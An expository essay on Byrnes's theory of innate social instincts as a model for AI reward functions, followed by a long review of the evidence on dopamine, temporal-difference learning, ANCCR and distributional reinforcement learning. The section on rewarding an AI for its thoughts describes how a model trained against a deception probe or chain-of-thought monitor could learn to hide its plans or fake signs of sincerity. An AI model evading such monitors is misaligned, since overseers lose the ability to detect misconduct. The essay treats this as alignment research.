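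Computer modelling gives some support to the idea that innate cues can lead a learner to more abstract concepts. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012 that infants might start with the ability to detect one object moving another. This would help them pick out hands, because hands move things. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, an infant who could recognise hands and faces could then learn to tell where someone was looking. The model shows how such a process might work, but it doesn't show that infants use it.

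The specific social circuits are the least certain part of the theory. Byrnes considers the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the learned predictors, "rock-solid", and he is fairly confident about the role of attention. But he calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where the flag for thinking about another person might be, and suggests that experimenters look for it by finding the cells that detect faces and testing each area they send signals to. He also predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status than compassion, but he has not checked. The May 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still describes itself as a sketch. Marblestone agrees that neither the biology nor the algorithms is complete, and expects that testing them would take large brain-mapping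 projects and probably more than a few years.

### If future AI does not resemble the brain

Marblestone accepts that the theory may have little relevance to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without becoming more like brains. Byrnes disagrees, arguing in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that the reward function will matter whichever approach developers take.

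He thinks the only practical ways for an AI to do impressive things are to imitate people who do them or to search for actions that bring about some result. In his view, language models get their kindness and nearly all their ability from imitation. If they keep relying on it, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will overtake them. If developers instead train them to search for whatever works, the influence of human writing will weaken. In both cases, the most powerful AI would pursue results, and its reward function would largely determine which ones.

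To support this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in that position would invent new sciences, since that is roughly what they have done. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the only reliable way is to keep what works, and that after centuries of such selection little of their original training would remain.

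A commenter pointed out that people also keep ideas that work, without losing their social feelings. A model that began by imitating people might do the same. The commenter added that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so claims about where the models' abilities come from may go out of date quickly. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning mostly made a small model more reliable, which fits Byrnes's account.

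The commenter's point exposes a gap in the argument, because an AI could take its aims from imitation and still judge its methods by results. Byrnes expects further training to erode those aims, but the sealed world is a thought experiment and can't show how fast this would happen or whether developers could prevent it. Even if reward functions prove decisive, the human one may not be the right model. Marblestone himself warns that knowing exactly how the human brain is steered might not help anyone steer a superintelligence.

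### Spite and status

Human social instincts also cause much harm, and Byrnes's theory implies that some of it comes from the same circuit as compassion. If the colleague in the earlier example were an enemy, the sign would flip and their displeasure would bring a reward of +0.72. Byrnes thinks this produces spite and pleasure in others' misfortune. The wish for admiration makes people compete for status as well as follow norms. He suggests that a similar circuit makes people want others to fear them.

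Even sympathy can make people callous. Because it makes the sight of suffering unpleasant, a person can get relief either by helping or by avoiding sympathy. *Social drives 1* describes several ways to avoid it, such as concentrating on a person's deformities instead of their face, deciding that they are an enemy, or convincing oneself that they are fine. Byrnes sees dehumanisation as a result of this avoidance. People can also feel sympathy for things that can't suffer, as when someone worries about the welfare of a teddy bear.

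One reply is that engineers need not copy everything. Marblestone wants to borrow the brain's methods of training itself without reproducing it exactly, so a designer could try to leave out enmity and the desire to be feared. But these drives may restrain one another. Sympathy alone would lead people to want to secretly put antidepressants in an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't want to do such things because they also want approval. A designer who removed status-seeking might also remove that restraint.

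Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, which might show whether the parts can be separated. He also thinks a research programme could develop from a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he takes hope from maternal instinct, which lets a baby influence a far more capable mother. Maternal instinct may be a better model than ordinary sociability, since people would be the weaker party in dealings with a powerful AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has begun to consider how designers might use something like human drives, but he says the ideas need much more scrutiny.

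### Rewarding an AI for its thoughts

To give an AI rewards of this kind, developers would need a tool that reads its internal activity, such as a probe that detects when it is planning to deceive someone. Training on the probe's output would make the AI less likely to have thoughts that set off the probe. But the AI would receive the same reward whether it had stopped planning deceptions or had begun to represent them in a form the probe couldn't detect. A commenter on Byrnes's post about behaviourist rewards made this objection, arguing that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it could learn to fool an outside judge, and Byrnes partly agreed.

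He had described a related danger in *Reward Is Not Enough*, where he imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns to make bad events less likely. When a spider runs at him on a camping trip, Ned becomes less keen on camping, which is useful. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears something scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. The systems that perceive the world and calculate reward therefore need training signals separate from the reward. Thought assessors meet this condition because they learn to predict innate reactions and are not rewarded for overly favourable predictions.

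Separate training protects the assessor, but it doesn't stop the rest of the brain from avoiding thoughts that the assessor marks as bad. People do this when they look away from suffering. Humans are therefore a mixed precedent for AI. Thought-based rewards lead many people to care about others, but people also learn to get around those rewards, and an AI with more control over its own thinking might do so more thoroughly.

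Byrnes hopes that if developers could give an AI good motives while it was still too unsophisticated to interfere with the tools that read its thoughts, it might later approve of those tools and leave them alone. He calls the period in between "the Fraught Valley" and getting through it a "terrifying awful mess". He later defended the use of such tools in training in a February 2026 post, though he called the defence "highly contingent" in the title.

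At least one leading developer keeps part of its training away from this risk. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Graders that cannot see the reasoning put no direct pressure on the model to make it look good, so the reasoning is more likely to remain useful to people who monitor the model for misconduct. However, rewards from such graders are still behaviourist in Byrnes's terms and have the weakness he describes.

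A developer could combine the two approaches by rewarding one internal signal and leaving the chain of thought alone as an independent check. But the same network produces both the signal and the chain of thought, so training that taught the model to hide a plan from the probe might also change its chain of thought.

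## Whether dopamine neurons really signal temporal-difference errors

Arguments on all sides rely to some degree on the standard account, in which dopamine carries a temporal-difference (TD) error. But much of the evidence for it up to 2013 fitted the older Rescorla-Wagner rule about as well. Better instruments have since allowed sharper tests. Researchers can give a mouse a protein that glows when dopamine reaches it, then measure the glow through an optical fibre as the mouse learns. The results have led researchers to propose several alternatives to the TD account and several revisions of it.

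### Looking back for causes

The most developed rival to the TD account is ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, describe it in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. A TD learner that hears a tone predicts how much reward will follow. An ANCCR learner waits until something meaningful happens, such as the arrival of sugar water, and then searches its memory for what came before. Jeong and colleagues argue that this takes less effort because rewards are much rarer than the sights and sounds that might predict them.

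In the model, each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. When a reward arrives, the learner compares the strength of the cue's trace with its usual strength. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* sets out the calculation, which in simplified form is

retrospective contingency = average trace when rewards arrive − average trace at all times

If a tone's trace averages 0.8 when rewards arrive and 0.1 overall, the contingency is 0.7, so the tone comes before reward far more often than expected by chance. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a forecast. Suppose a tone came before 8 of the last 10 rewards and sounded 16 times in total. The backward probability, that a tone preceded a given reward, is 0.8. Multiplying it by 10/16 gives the forward probability, that a reward will follow a given tone, which is 0.5. ANCCR combines the backward and forward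 measures and subtracts whatever other cues already explain. Dopamine carries the result, which marks an event as meaningful and so worth finding a cause for.

ANCCR reproduces blocking and many other classic results in simulation. Jeong and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments tested dopamine only where the two theories make similar predictions.

### Eleven tests on mice

To distinguish between the theories, the researchers measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. In the first test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water without warning, on average 12 seconds apart.

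On the TD account, the first drops should produce the largest errors, because the mouse expects nothing. As it learns that sugar comes in this place, waiting gains some value and the error at each drop shrinks slightly. If waiting came to be worth 0.2, for instance, the error would fall from 1 to 0.8. ANCCR instead predicts that the response will rise, because it depends on the gap between the rate of sugar calculated at each drop and the baseline rate, and both rates are close to zero at first.

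In every mouse, the response grew with experience and then levelled off. This may be the hardest of the results for the TD account to explain, because the prediction error should be largest when the animal doesn't expect the reward at all. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which Jeong and colleagues take as evidence that the mice valued sugar from the start. That seems likely, but licking doesn't directly measure the reward term in the TD equation, which could have grown as the sugar became familiar.

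The other tests covered many aspects of learning. Jeong and colleagues report that the mice behaved as ANCCR predicted in all of them.

| Test | Prediction of conventional TD models | Prediction of ANCCR, and result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer gap since the last unannounced drop | Smaller response to the next drop | Larger response |
| A tone comes to predict sugar | Dopamine and licking change together | Dopamine responds to the tone long before licking begins |
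| Delay after the tone grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change |
| The old 3-second mark passes without sugar | Dopamine dips | No dip |
| Sugar stops coming | Response to the tone fades to zero as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking |
| Extra sugar arrives between trials | No change, if the model covers only the trial | Response to the tone falls quickly |
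| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dopamine dips | Smaller but positive response |
| Early learning about a tone and a delayed reward | A burst moves back from sugar to tone | No moving burst |
| One cue predicts a second, which predicts sugar | Response to the second cue grows first | Responses grow together |
| Experimenters suppress dopamine from the second cue until the sugar | No learning about the first cue | Every mouse learns |

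Researchers dispute whether the dopamine burst moves gradually from the reward back to the cue during learning. Schultz's recordings had not shown this shift, but Amo, Uchida and colleagues reported one in 2022.

Several of the tests depend on how TD models represent time. Jeong and colleagues object that the usual method, a separate state for each moment after a cue, does not scale. With a state for every tenth of a second, a 3-second delay needs 30 states, but a 99-second gap between trials needs 990. The modeller also has to choose where the chain of states starts, which is usually at the cue. In the test with overlapping tones, sugar arrived three seconds after each tone ended, but the next tone could sound before then. A TD learner that restarts its chain at every tone treats the second tone as worse than expected, because the sugar now seems further away, but the mice evidently did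 not treat it that way.

### Errors computed over beliefs

Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard responded with an experiment on how closely a cue and a reward go together, so ANCCR should have predicted its results well. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with two odours. Odour A came on 40% of trials and was followed by water three-quarters of the time. Odour B came on 20% of trials and was never followed by water. The remaining trials were blank.

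They then divided the mice into three groups. Six mice continued as before. For 11 others, water arrived without warning on three-quarters of the trials that had been blank. The rest received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, preceded it. In every group, odour A still led to water as often as before.

When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked much less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. When odour C preceded the extra water, licking after odour A hardly changed and the dopamine response fell much less. A standard measure of contingency, the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, cannot explain this difference because it is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for both groups. ANCCR has a similar problem, because half the rewards follow odour A in both groups. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with about 21,000 combinations of settings,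 and none produced the observed pattern.

A TD learner can tell the groups apart because its response to odour A depends on how good things looked just beforehand. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that discounting halves the value of water between an odour and the water, and halves it again while the mouse waits for a trial. Odour A is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Counting only the next trial gives these figures:

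| Condition | Value of waiting | Error when odour A appears |
|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375) = 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Extra water announced by odour C | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.375) = 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Extra water without warning | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.225 | 0.15 |

Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable because it needs no further delay after an odour. Odour A then brings less of an improvement.

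The calculation works only if the learner represents the time between trials, and Qian and colleagues tried several ways of representing it. The model predicted no change in either group when it had no states for the wait, and a similar fall in both when it had a perfect clock. A version with a fuzzy clock also failed. Treating the whole wait as one unchanging context gave the right pattern but needed steeper discounting than other experiments had found.

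The best version divided the wait into an early state, when no trial is due, and a late state, when one may start at any moment. The mouse can't observe which state it is in, so it assigns each a probability, or belief. If the chance of moving to the late state is 0.2 per step, its belief in the late state rises from 0.2 after one step to 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. The value of waiting is the average of the two states' values, weighted by these beliefs. Licking behaviour supported this version, because mice that received unannounced water stopped licking when they smelled odour B, then gradually started again as the next trial approached. Mice also tended to show a weaker dopamine response to odour A when they had licked more beforehand, though that result was borderline and came from only eight mice.

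The idea that dopamine errors are computed over beliefs predates this dispute. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, from 2018, describes mice that received rewards of different sizes in blocks of trials. If a mouse knows small rewards of 1 and large rewards of 10, to use invented numbers, a reward of 4 may seem like a generous small reward, with an error of +3. A reward of 6 may persuade the mouse that it is in a large-reward block, which makes the reward disappointing, with an error of −4. Early in a block, dopamine did not rise steadily with the size of the reward, and only errors computed over beliefs reproduced this pattern.

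In a more recent experiment, mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports that models with beliefs accounted for the mice's dopamine release better than standard reinforcement learning models did. But one of the successful models used only Bayesian inference, so the experiment supports the role of beliefs more clearly than it supports TD learning.

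### How the defenders of ANCCR reply

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation of Qian and colleagues' result. Odours A and C both came before water, so the mice may have learned to treat them as equivalent. If so, every reward in the group with odour C still followed a familiar kind of cue, which would have protected the learned association between odour A and water in a way that unannounced water did not.

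This is plausible, because Qian and colleagues' own simulated networks came to represent odours A and C in nearly the same way. But after a simpler version of ANCCR failed, the reply added an assumption about how mice represent the task. Jeong and colleagues accuse TD theorists of doing the same. An experiment could test the assumption by varying how similar the two odours are. If the assumption is right, greater similarity should protect odour A better.

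The speed of learning also provides evidence for ANCCR. TD models with a fixed learning rate predict that a mouse will learn more in an hour if it experiences more pairings of a cue and a reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that, across many conditions, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Mice would therefore learn about as much from six pairings ten minutes apart as from sixty pairings a minute apart. ANCCR explains this by tying its learning rate to how often rewards come. A TD theorist could borrow the same rule, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such flexibility might improve TD simulations, but the rule doesn't follow from the formula for the TD error.

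*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* gives another account of timing, in which learning depends on how much information a cue provides about when rewards will come. In the experiment, mice could earn a reward about every 20 seconds except during an 80-second tone, and their dopamine changed abruptly when the tone began and ended. A TD model would also predict errors at those moments, because the expected reward changes, so this result does not distinguish between the accounts.

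### Dopamine as a learning rate

Other researchers think dopamine controls how much an animal learns from an experience without supplying the error itself. The difference is easiest to see as two rules:

- TD account: change in value = learning rate × dopamine
- Learning-rate account: change in behaviour = dopamine × separate error

If the separate error is zero, a burst of dopamine should produce no learning under the second rule, but it still produces learning under the first.

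Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, tracked the face and body movements of untrained mice as they learned that a cue predicted a delayed reward. The strength of a mouse's initial dopamine response to reward predicted how its learned behaviour developed, but not how a value signal for the cue developed. The researchers also altered dopamine by amounts close to its natural range. Several effects contradicted value learning but matched a neural network that improved its policy directly and used dopamine to set the learning rate.

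In 2026 Grima, Dudman and colleagues extended the idea to animals foraging among many options. Their model used one learning rate for all the options. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens followed that rate, and altering dopamine changed learning as the model predicted.

In Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment, activating dopamine cells made rats learn about a redundant cue. This is simple to explain if dopamine signals a prediction error. If dopamine sets a learning rate instead, some separate error must have remained for it to amplify. The stimulation might also have just made the reward seem better, but *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) describes a later experiment that favoured a prediction error over that explanation.

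The two accounts may each describe part of the system. A larger natural error produces faster learning, so a signal that carries error can look like one that sets the learning rate. To tell them apart, experimenters need to vary dopamine and error separately, using dopamine bursts of natural size.

### Errors about things other than reward

Suppose a rat expects chocolate milk and gets an equally good drop of vanilla milk. Its reward prediction error is zero, although it can still learn that the flavor has changed. In 2025, Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum reviewed experiments on such changes in rats and people and concluded that dopamine also helps animals learn features of a reward that do not affect its value.

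*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which the first stage of learning involved no reward. Rats first learned that one neutral cue predicted another, and only later did the researchers pair a cue with reward. In the first stage, every reward and every value in the TD formula is zero, so the TD error should be zero too. But dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. It also tracked errors in predicting reward once rewards began.

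Interfering with dopamine gives a similar result. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented rats with a cue after a reward instead of before it. Rats trained this way normally learn both an excitatory and an inhibitory association between the cue and the specific reward. When the researchers silenced dopamine cells between the reward and the cue, the rats learned neither. Control tests suggested that the cue had not become unpleasant or easy to ignore. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine provides a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

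These findings may still fit the TD rule, because a learner could replace reward in the formula with "the light comes on" and learn to predict lights by the same method. But they contradict the idea that dopamine carries only one number about reward.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) propose that some dopamine neurons signal the difference between the action an animal takes and the action it usually takes in that situation. The first time a mouse turns right at a high tone, the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error falls to 0.5 on the second right turn and 0.25 on the third. The tone comes to prompt the turn through repetition alone, and reward matters only because it first led the mouse to make the turn.

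This would explain how habits can outlast the rewards that started them. It might also help to explain Parkinson's disease, which reward errors do not. According to Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding?*, the cells that carry action errors are the type that the disease destroys. Their loss could disrupt habitual movements such as walking while sparing more flexible ones. The researchers were still testing whether blocking the signal stops habits from forming.

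Another laboratory placed fine fibres throughout the striatum and found dopamine signals for departures from the best path to a goal. The signals varied from the front of the striatum to the back. Positive signals appeared early in learning and negative ones later. These signals look much like TD errors computed over positions in space. With a discount factor of 0.9, a place three steps from a reward of 1 is worth 0.729. A step towards the reward gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and a step away gives 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729, or about −0.14. A single error broadcast throughout the striatum would still not explain why the signals differ between regions.

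### Splitting one error among many cells

In the standard model, every dopamine cell signals the same error. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes recordings from mice in which cells responded to different things, including the animal's position and speed. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton theorist who received the data from a collaborator, has tried to account for such differences within the TD framework.

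In 2024 Daw, Rachel Lee and colleagues suggested that each dopamine neuron computes a prediction error for particular features of the situation. A mouse in a corridor might predict reward partly from its position and partly from objects on the walls. If a tower on the left raised the prediction by 0.3 while the mouse's position lowered it by 0.1, one neuron would signal +0.3 and another −0.1, which add up to the ordinary temporal-difference error of +0.2. All the neurons could still respond to an unexpected reward, because no part of the prediction accounted for it.

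Such specialised signals could affect what an animal learns. In another experiment, mice did better with stimuli on one side when researchers activated dopamine fibres in the striatum on the opposite side of the brain as the stimuli appeared. Sending different errors to different regions could simplify learning, because each region would have fewer features to consider. Feature-specific errors are distinct from two other extensions of the standard model, which encode a whole range of possible rewards or several discount rates.

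### The slow ramp before reward

Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the standard model does not predict. Value rises on the way to a reward, but a trained learner already predicts the rise, so its error stays at zero.

One explanation is that the ramp signals value. Uchida's laboratory tested this in 2020 by suddenly moving mice nearer to or further from a reward in virtual reality. If dopamine signalled value, it should have jumped when a mouse was moved nearer and then stayed high. Instead, it rose briefly when the mouse was moved forward and fell briefly when it was moved back, as expected if dopamine signals changes in value. In *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter, Uchida argues that ANCCR does not produce this pattern. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that their model reproduced the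 results, but Uchida's group examined the output of their code and disagreed.

A model published in eLife in 2026 explains the ramp with two learning systems, as Gazeta.ru's *Ученые разгадали одну из давних загадок человеческого мозга* (2026) reports. A fast system in the frontal cortex uses a mental map to work out how close the reward is. A slow system involving the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, gradually stores the value of each situation. A simplified version of the error is

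δ = r + γ × fast value (next) − slow value (now)

Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the fast system already knows the true values. The error then equals the part of each value that the slow system has yet to learn:

| Steps to reward | True value | Error when the slow system has learned half | Error when it has learned 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
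| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The gap is widest near the reward, where there is most to learn, and it narrows with practice, which is consistent with the finding that dopamine ramps flatten after long training. The model also learned the values of its environment faster than standard models. It correctly predicted that changing the reward would immediately alter dopamine on every route to it, because the fast system can update its map without the animal travelling each route again.

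In experiments by Namboodiri's laboratory, ramps appeared only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial, and any explanation has to account for this. ANCCR does so by shortening the memory trace when rewards come often. Only moments close to the reward then have a strong link with it, so the signal climbs as the reward approaches. It is not clear that the model with two systems would predict the same dependence on the gap.

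### A circuit that subtracts the recent past

Most of these arguments compare the shape of a dopamine signal with the output of an equation. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cells that might do the calculation. It studies D1 neurons, cells in the striatum that connect with the dopamine cells of the midbrain.

Natural rewards activate many parts of the brain, so to isolate this circuit the researchers paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over time the D1 neurons responded more strongly to the odour, as they do when an odour predicts water. These neurons could therefore carry the learned value.

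When the researchers stimulated the D1 neurons, the dopamine cells fired a burst and then went quiet. The burst reflects the present input, and the delayed inhibition subtracts the input from a moment earlier. If D1 activity over six moments is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the result is roughly 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1. A rise in value produces a burst, a fall produces a dip, and a steady high value produces no signal. These signals track the change in value, which the TD formula requires.

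The balance between the two effects could also set the discount factor. If the burst has a strength of 0.9 and the inhibition a strength of 1, the circuit computes 0.9 × V(next) − V(now). Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that differences in this balance might help explain why some individuals are more impulsive than others.

The circuit responded in the same way in mice that had received no odour training or earlier stimulation, so it seems to exist before this kind of learning begins. The study makes it less likely that dopamine signals just happen to resemble TD errors in simple tasks, because the circuit calculates a difference whatever the input represents.

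The work was still a preprint when Mesa described it in June 2026. The mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. The researchers measured changes in facial expression after odour training, and Kauê Costa, who led the study of neutral cues, told Mesa that the case would be stronger with evidence that the animals' choices changed. Namboodiri argues that the findings do not entirely rule out ANCCR, which also calculates a difference between the present and previous situations. Artificial stimulation shows what the circuit can do, but dopamine cells may sometimes respond differently to natural inputs.

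### Whether TD models can fit anything

Jeong and colleagues argue that TD models are "currently unfalsifiable" because a theorist can choose any states for them. The response to an early failure gives this argument some support. The 1996 model wrongly predicted that dopamine firing would dip after juice arrived early, and theorists blamed how the model represented time rather than its error formula.

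*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports a similar, more recent case. In the earlier worked example, the error at the tone grows as the error at the juice shrinks. In this study, dopamine responses to outcomes shrank as mice learned, but responses to cues did not grow to match. A TD model could still capture the main results, because the mouse's skill at the task determined how often it earned a reward.

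When researchers can try several models, the success of any one is weaker evidence. If five models each had an independent one-in-three chance of fitting a result by luck, at least one would fit about 87% of the time. Qian and colleagues tried about five ways of representing the task. But they also used independent constraints, rejecting one version because its discounting was implausible and comparing others with the mice's licking.

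The researchers then left themselves even fewer modelling choices by letting a neural network learn its own states. The network received only the same odours and rewards as the mice, and it used TD errors to improve its forecasts. It came to fit the dopamine results, and its internal activity resembled the beliefs in the hand-built model. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* had already reported such representations in other tasks. The researchers still chose the network's size and how to train it, and they admit that training it in batches is biologically implausible.

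Other predictions hold for almost any choice of states. A sudden increase in expected reward should produce a brief burst of dopamine activity, as it did when mice jumped forward in virtual reality. Dopamine activity should dip more when a reward that was 90% likely is left out than when one that was 10% likely is. According to the essay in The Transmitter, ANCCR needs extra assumptions to reproduce this. Jeong and colleagues' first test also examined a prediction of this kind, and its result counts against TD learning. A defender of TD learning cannot easily explain that result by changing how the mouse tracks time, because no choice of states makes an unexpected reward more than fully surprising. Qian and colleagues' experiment did not address that result.

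So the charge is fair against TD learning as a general family, but less fair against a model whose states and settings researchers fix in advance. Researchers can also adjust ANCCR, which has 12 parameters and now includes an assumption about similar cues. A better test would be for both sides to publish predictions from fixed models before anyone collects the data.

### What the dispute means for machines

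As of 2026, researchers on both sides accept that brief dopamine signals help animals learn and that these signals depend on what the animal has already learned. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning uses TD errors, or even dopamine, and Namboodiri grants that the D1 circuit computes a temporal difference. They disagree mainly about whether that computation is best explained by forecasts of future reward or searches for past causes. The case for beliefs and the D1 circuit currently favors TD learning in the nucleus accumbens, but how learning speed depends on the time between rewards remains a serious problem for the theory. It is also unclear how the signals for actions, neutral cues and particular features fit together, and whether one theory should cover them all.

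This dispute most threatens the claim that the brain's success supports TD methods in machines. If Coddington and colleagues are right, the brain would instead be a precedent for learning a policy directly and adjusting the learning rate, which is somewhat closer to how developers train language models without a critic. If ANCCR is right, engineers might try methods that use most of their computation on rare, important events. Even if dopamine does carry TD errors, the work on beliefs suggests that an animal's success depends heavily on how it represents its situation, which the error formula does not specify.

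The Transmitter's essay defends the TD account of dopamine partly by pointing to the success of TD learning in machines. Anyone who treats that success as evidence about the brain cannot also cite the brain as independent evidence that TD learning works in machines.

If the TD account of dopamine fails, little changes for Silver and Sutton's argument or for the engineers' case for methods such as GRPO. Byrnes's theory depends more on what dopamine does, since it requires many teaching signals that each train a different prediction. Errors about neutral cues and particular features make that arrangement more plausible, but they do not show that any of the signals predict innate social reactions. As Daw told Mesa, it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth in the first place.

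## Whether the brain's richer value signals make artificial agents learn better

In the standard account of dopamine, every cell signals the same error in a single prediction of average future reward. Recordings from mice suggest that the cells differ in two ways. After the same cue, some cells' responses reflect a higher predicted reward than others', and some reflect rewards further in the future. Engineers can build both kinds of variety into a program and measure whether it learns better, so this is a rare case where they can directly test whether resembling the brain helps a machine.

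### Optimistic and pessimistic units

Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing the other half. A learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles at a prediction of about 0.5, where its upward and downward corrections balance. Now give the learner two learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. Its prediction V settles where

0.5 × α⁺ × (1 − V) = 0.5 × α⁻ × V

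which gives V = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). A unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors therefore settles at 0.75. At that point a reward brings an error of only +0.25, which counts triple, and a missing reward brings an error of −0.75. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 0.25.

A prediction of 0.75 reveals little by itself, because a neutral unit would also predict 0.75 for a cue that led to reward three-quarters of the time. The information lies in the differences between units. Take one cue that always brings 4 drops of water and another that brings either 2 or 6 with equal chance:

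| Unit | Always 4 drops | 2 or 6 drops |
|---|---|---|
| Learns three times as fast from negative errors | 4 | 3 |
| Learns equally fast from both | 4 | 4 |
| Learns three times as fast from positive errors | 4 | 5 |

The neutral unit alone cannot distinguish the cues, but the three units together can. Many units, each with a different ratio of learning rates, can together represent the whole distribution of possible rewards. Engineers call this distributional reinforcement learning.

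Statisticians call the numbers in the table expectiles. Another version of the method moves the prediction up or down by a fixed amount, regardless of the size of the error. In the first example, if a unit took steps of 3 up and 1 down, its prediction would rise until it reached 1. The unit would then have learned a quantile, the level that a given share of outcomes do not exceed.

Learning to predict rewards several steps ahead requires extra care. Suppose a first cue is equally likely to lead to a second cue or to a dead end, and half the time the second cue brings a reward of 1. The chance of reward at the first cue is a quarter, and the optimistic unit should settle at 0.5. If it used its own forecast of 0.75 at the second cue as if that were the actual reward, it would settle at about 0.56, because its optimism would be counted twice. The algorithm avoids this by computing the unit's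 target from the forecasts of all the units. How a brain might wire its cells to do the same is an open question.

### An algorithm in search of a brain

Distributional reinforcement learning improved artificial agents before researchers looked for it in the brain, so the brain did not supply this improvement. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos published an influential form of it, in which a program divides the range of possible future reward into bins, like a histogram, and learns a probability for each. The program did very well at Atari games. Dabney and Munos then worked with neuroscientists to look for something similar in mice, whereas Schultz had found his dopamine cells without looking for them.

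In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) reanalysed recordings that Uchida's laboratory had published. One of the original papers, *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, had emphasised what the cells had in common.

In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. For each of 40 dopamine cells, Dabney and colleagues estimated the reversal point, the size at which the response changed from a dip to a burst. Some cells reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest, although under the standard theory all of them should reverse at the same size. A drop of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 cells and lowered it in 10. Reversal points estimated from half of the data predicted those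 from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58, so the differences were not just noise.

The analysis covered firing from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the drop. It left out an earlier burst that followed drops of every size, so the pattern describes only the later part of the response.

In a second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some cells responded to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% odour, while others responded to it more as they did to the 10% odour. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, where chance alone would have produced about 3 in total. A cell's optimism had no relationship to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and one mouse had both kinds of cell active at once. These findings make it less likely that the variety came from a mouse's mood on the day, which was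 a possible explanation because most of the cells were recorded in different sessions.

The most specific prediction was that cells that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should also have high reversal points, if unequal learning rates make a cell optimistic. This held across all the mice and within the mouse with the most recorded cells. Dabney and colleagues also reconstructed the approximate spread of drop sizes from the cells' responses. The responses therefore contain this information, but the result doesn't show that the mouse's brain uses it.

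### Other reasons why cells might differ

Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, asked instead how cells with limited firing rates can represent rewards most precisely. A group of cells does this better if different cells specialise in different reward sizes. They calculated the best arrangement and found that dopamine cells in mice and macaques resemble it. In this arrangement, cells with higher thresholds have response curves that bend upwards more, so the curves are steeper above the threshold than below it. Dabney and colleagues took a very similar relationship as a sign of distributional learning. Dopamine cells might therefore vary because this helps them represent rewards precisely, whether or not the brain uses the variety to learn how rewards are spread.

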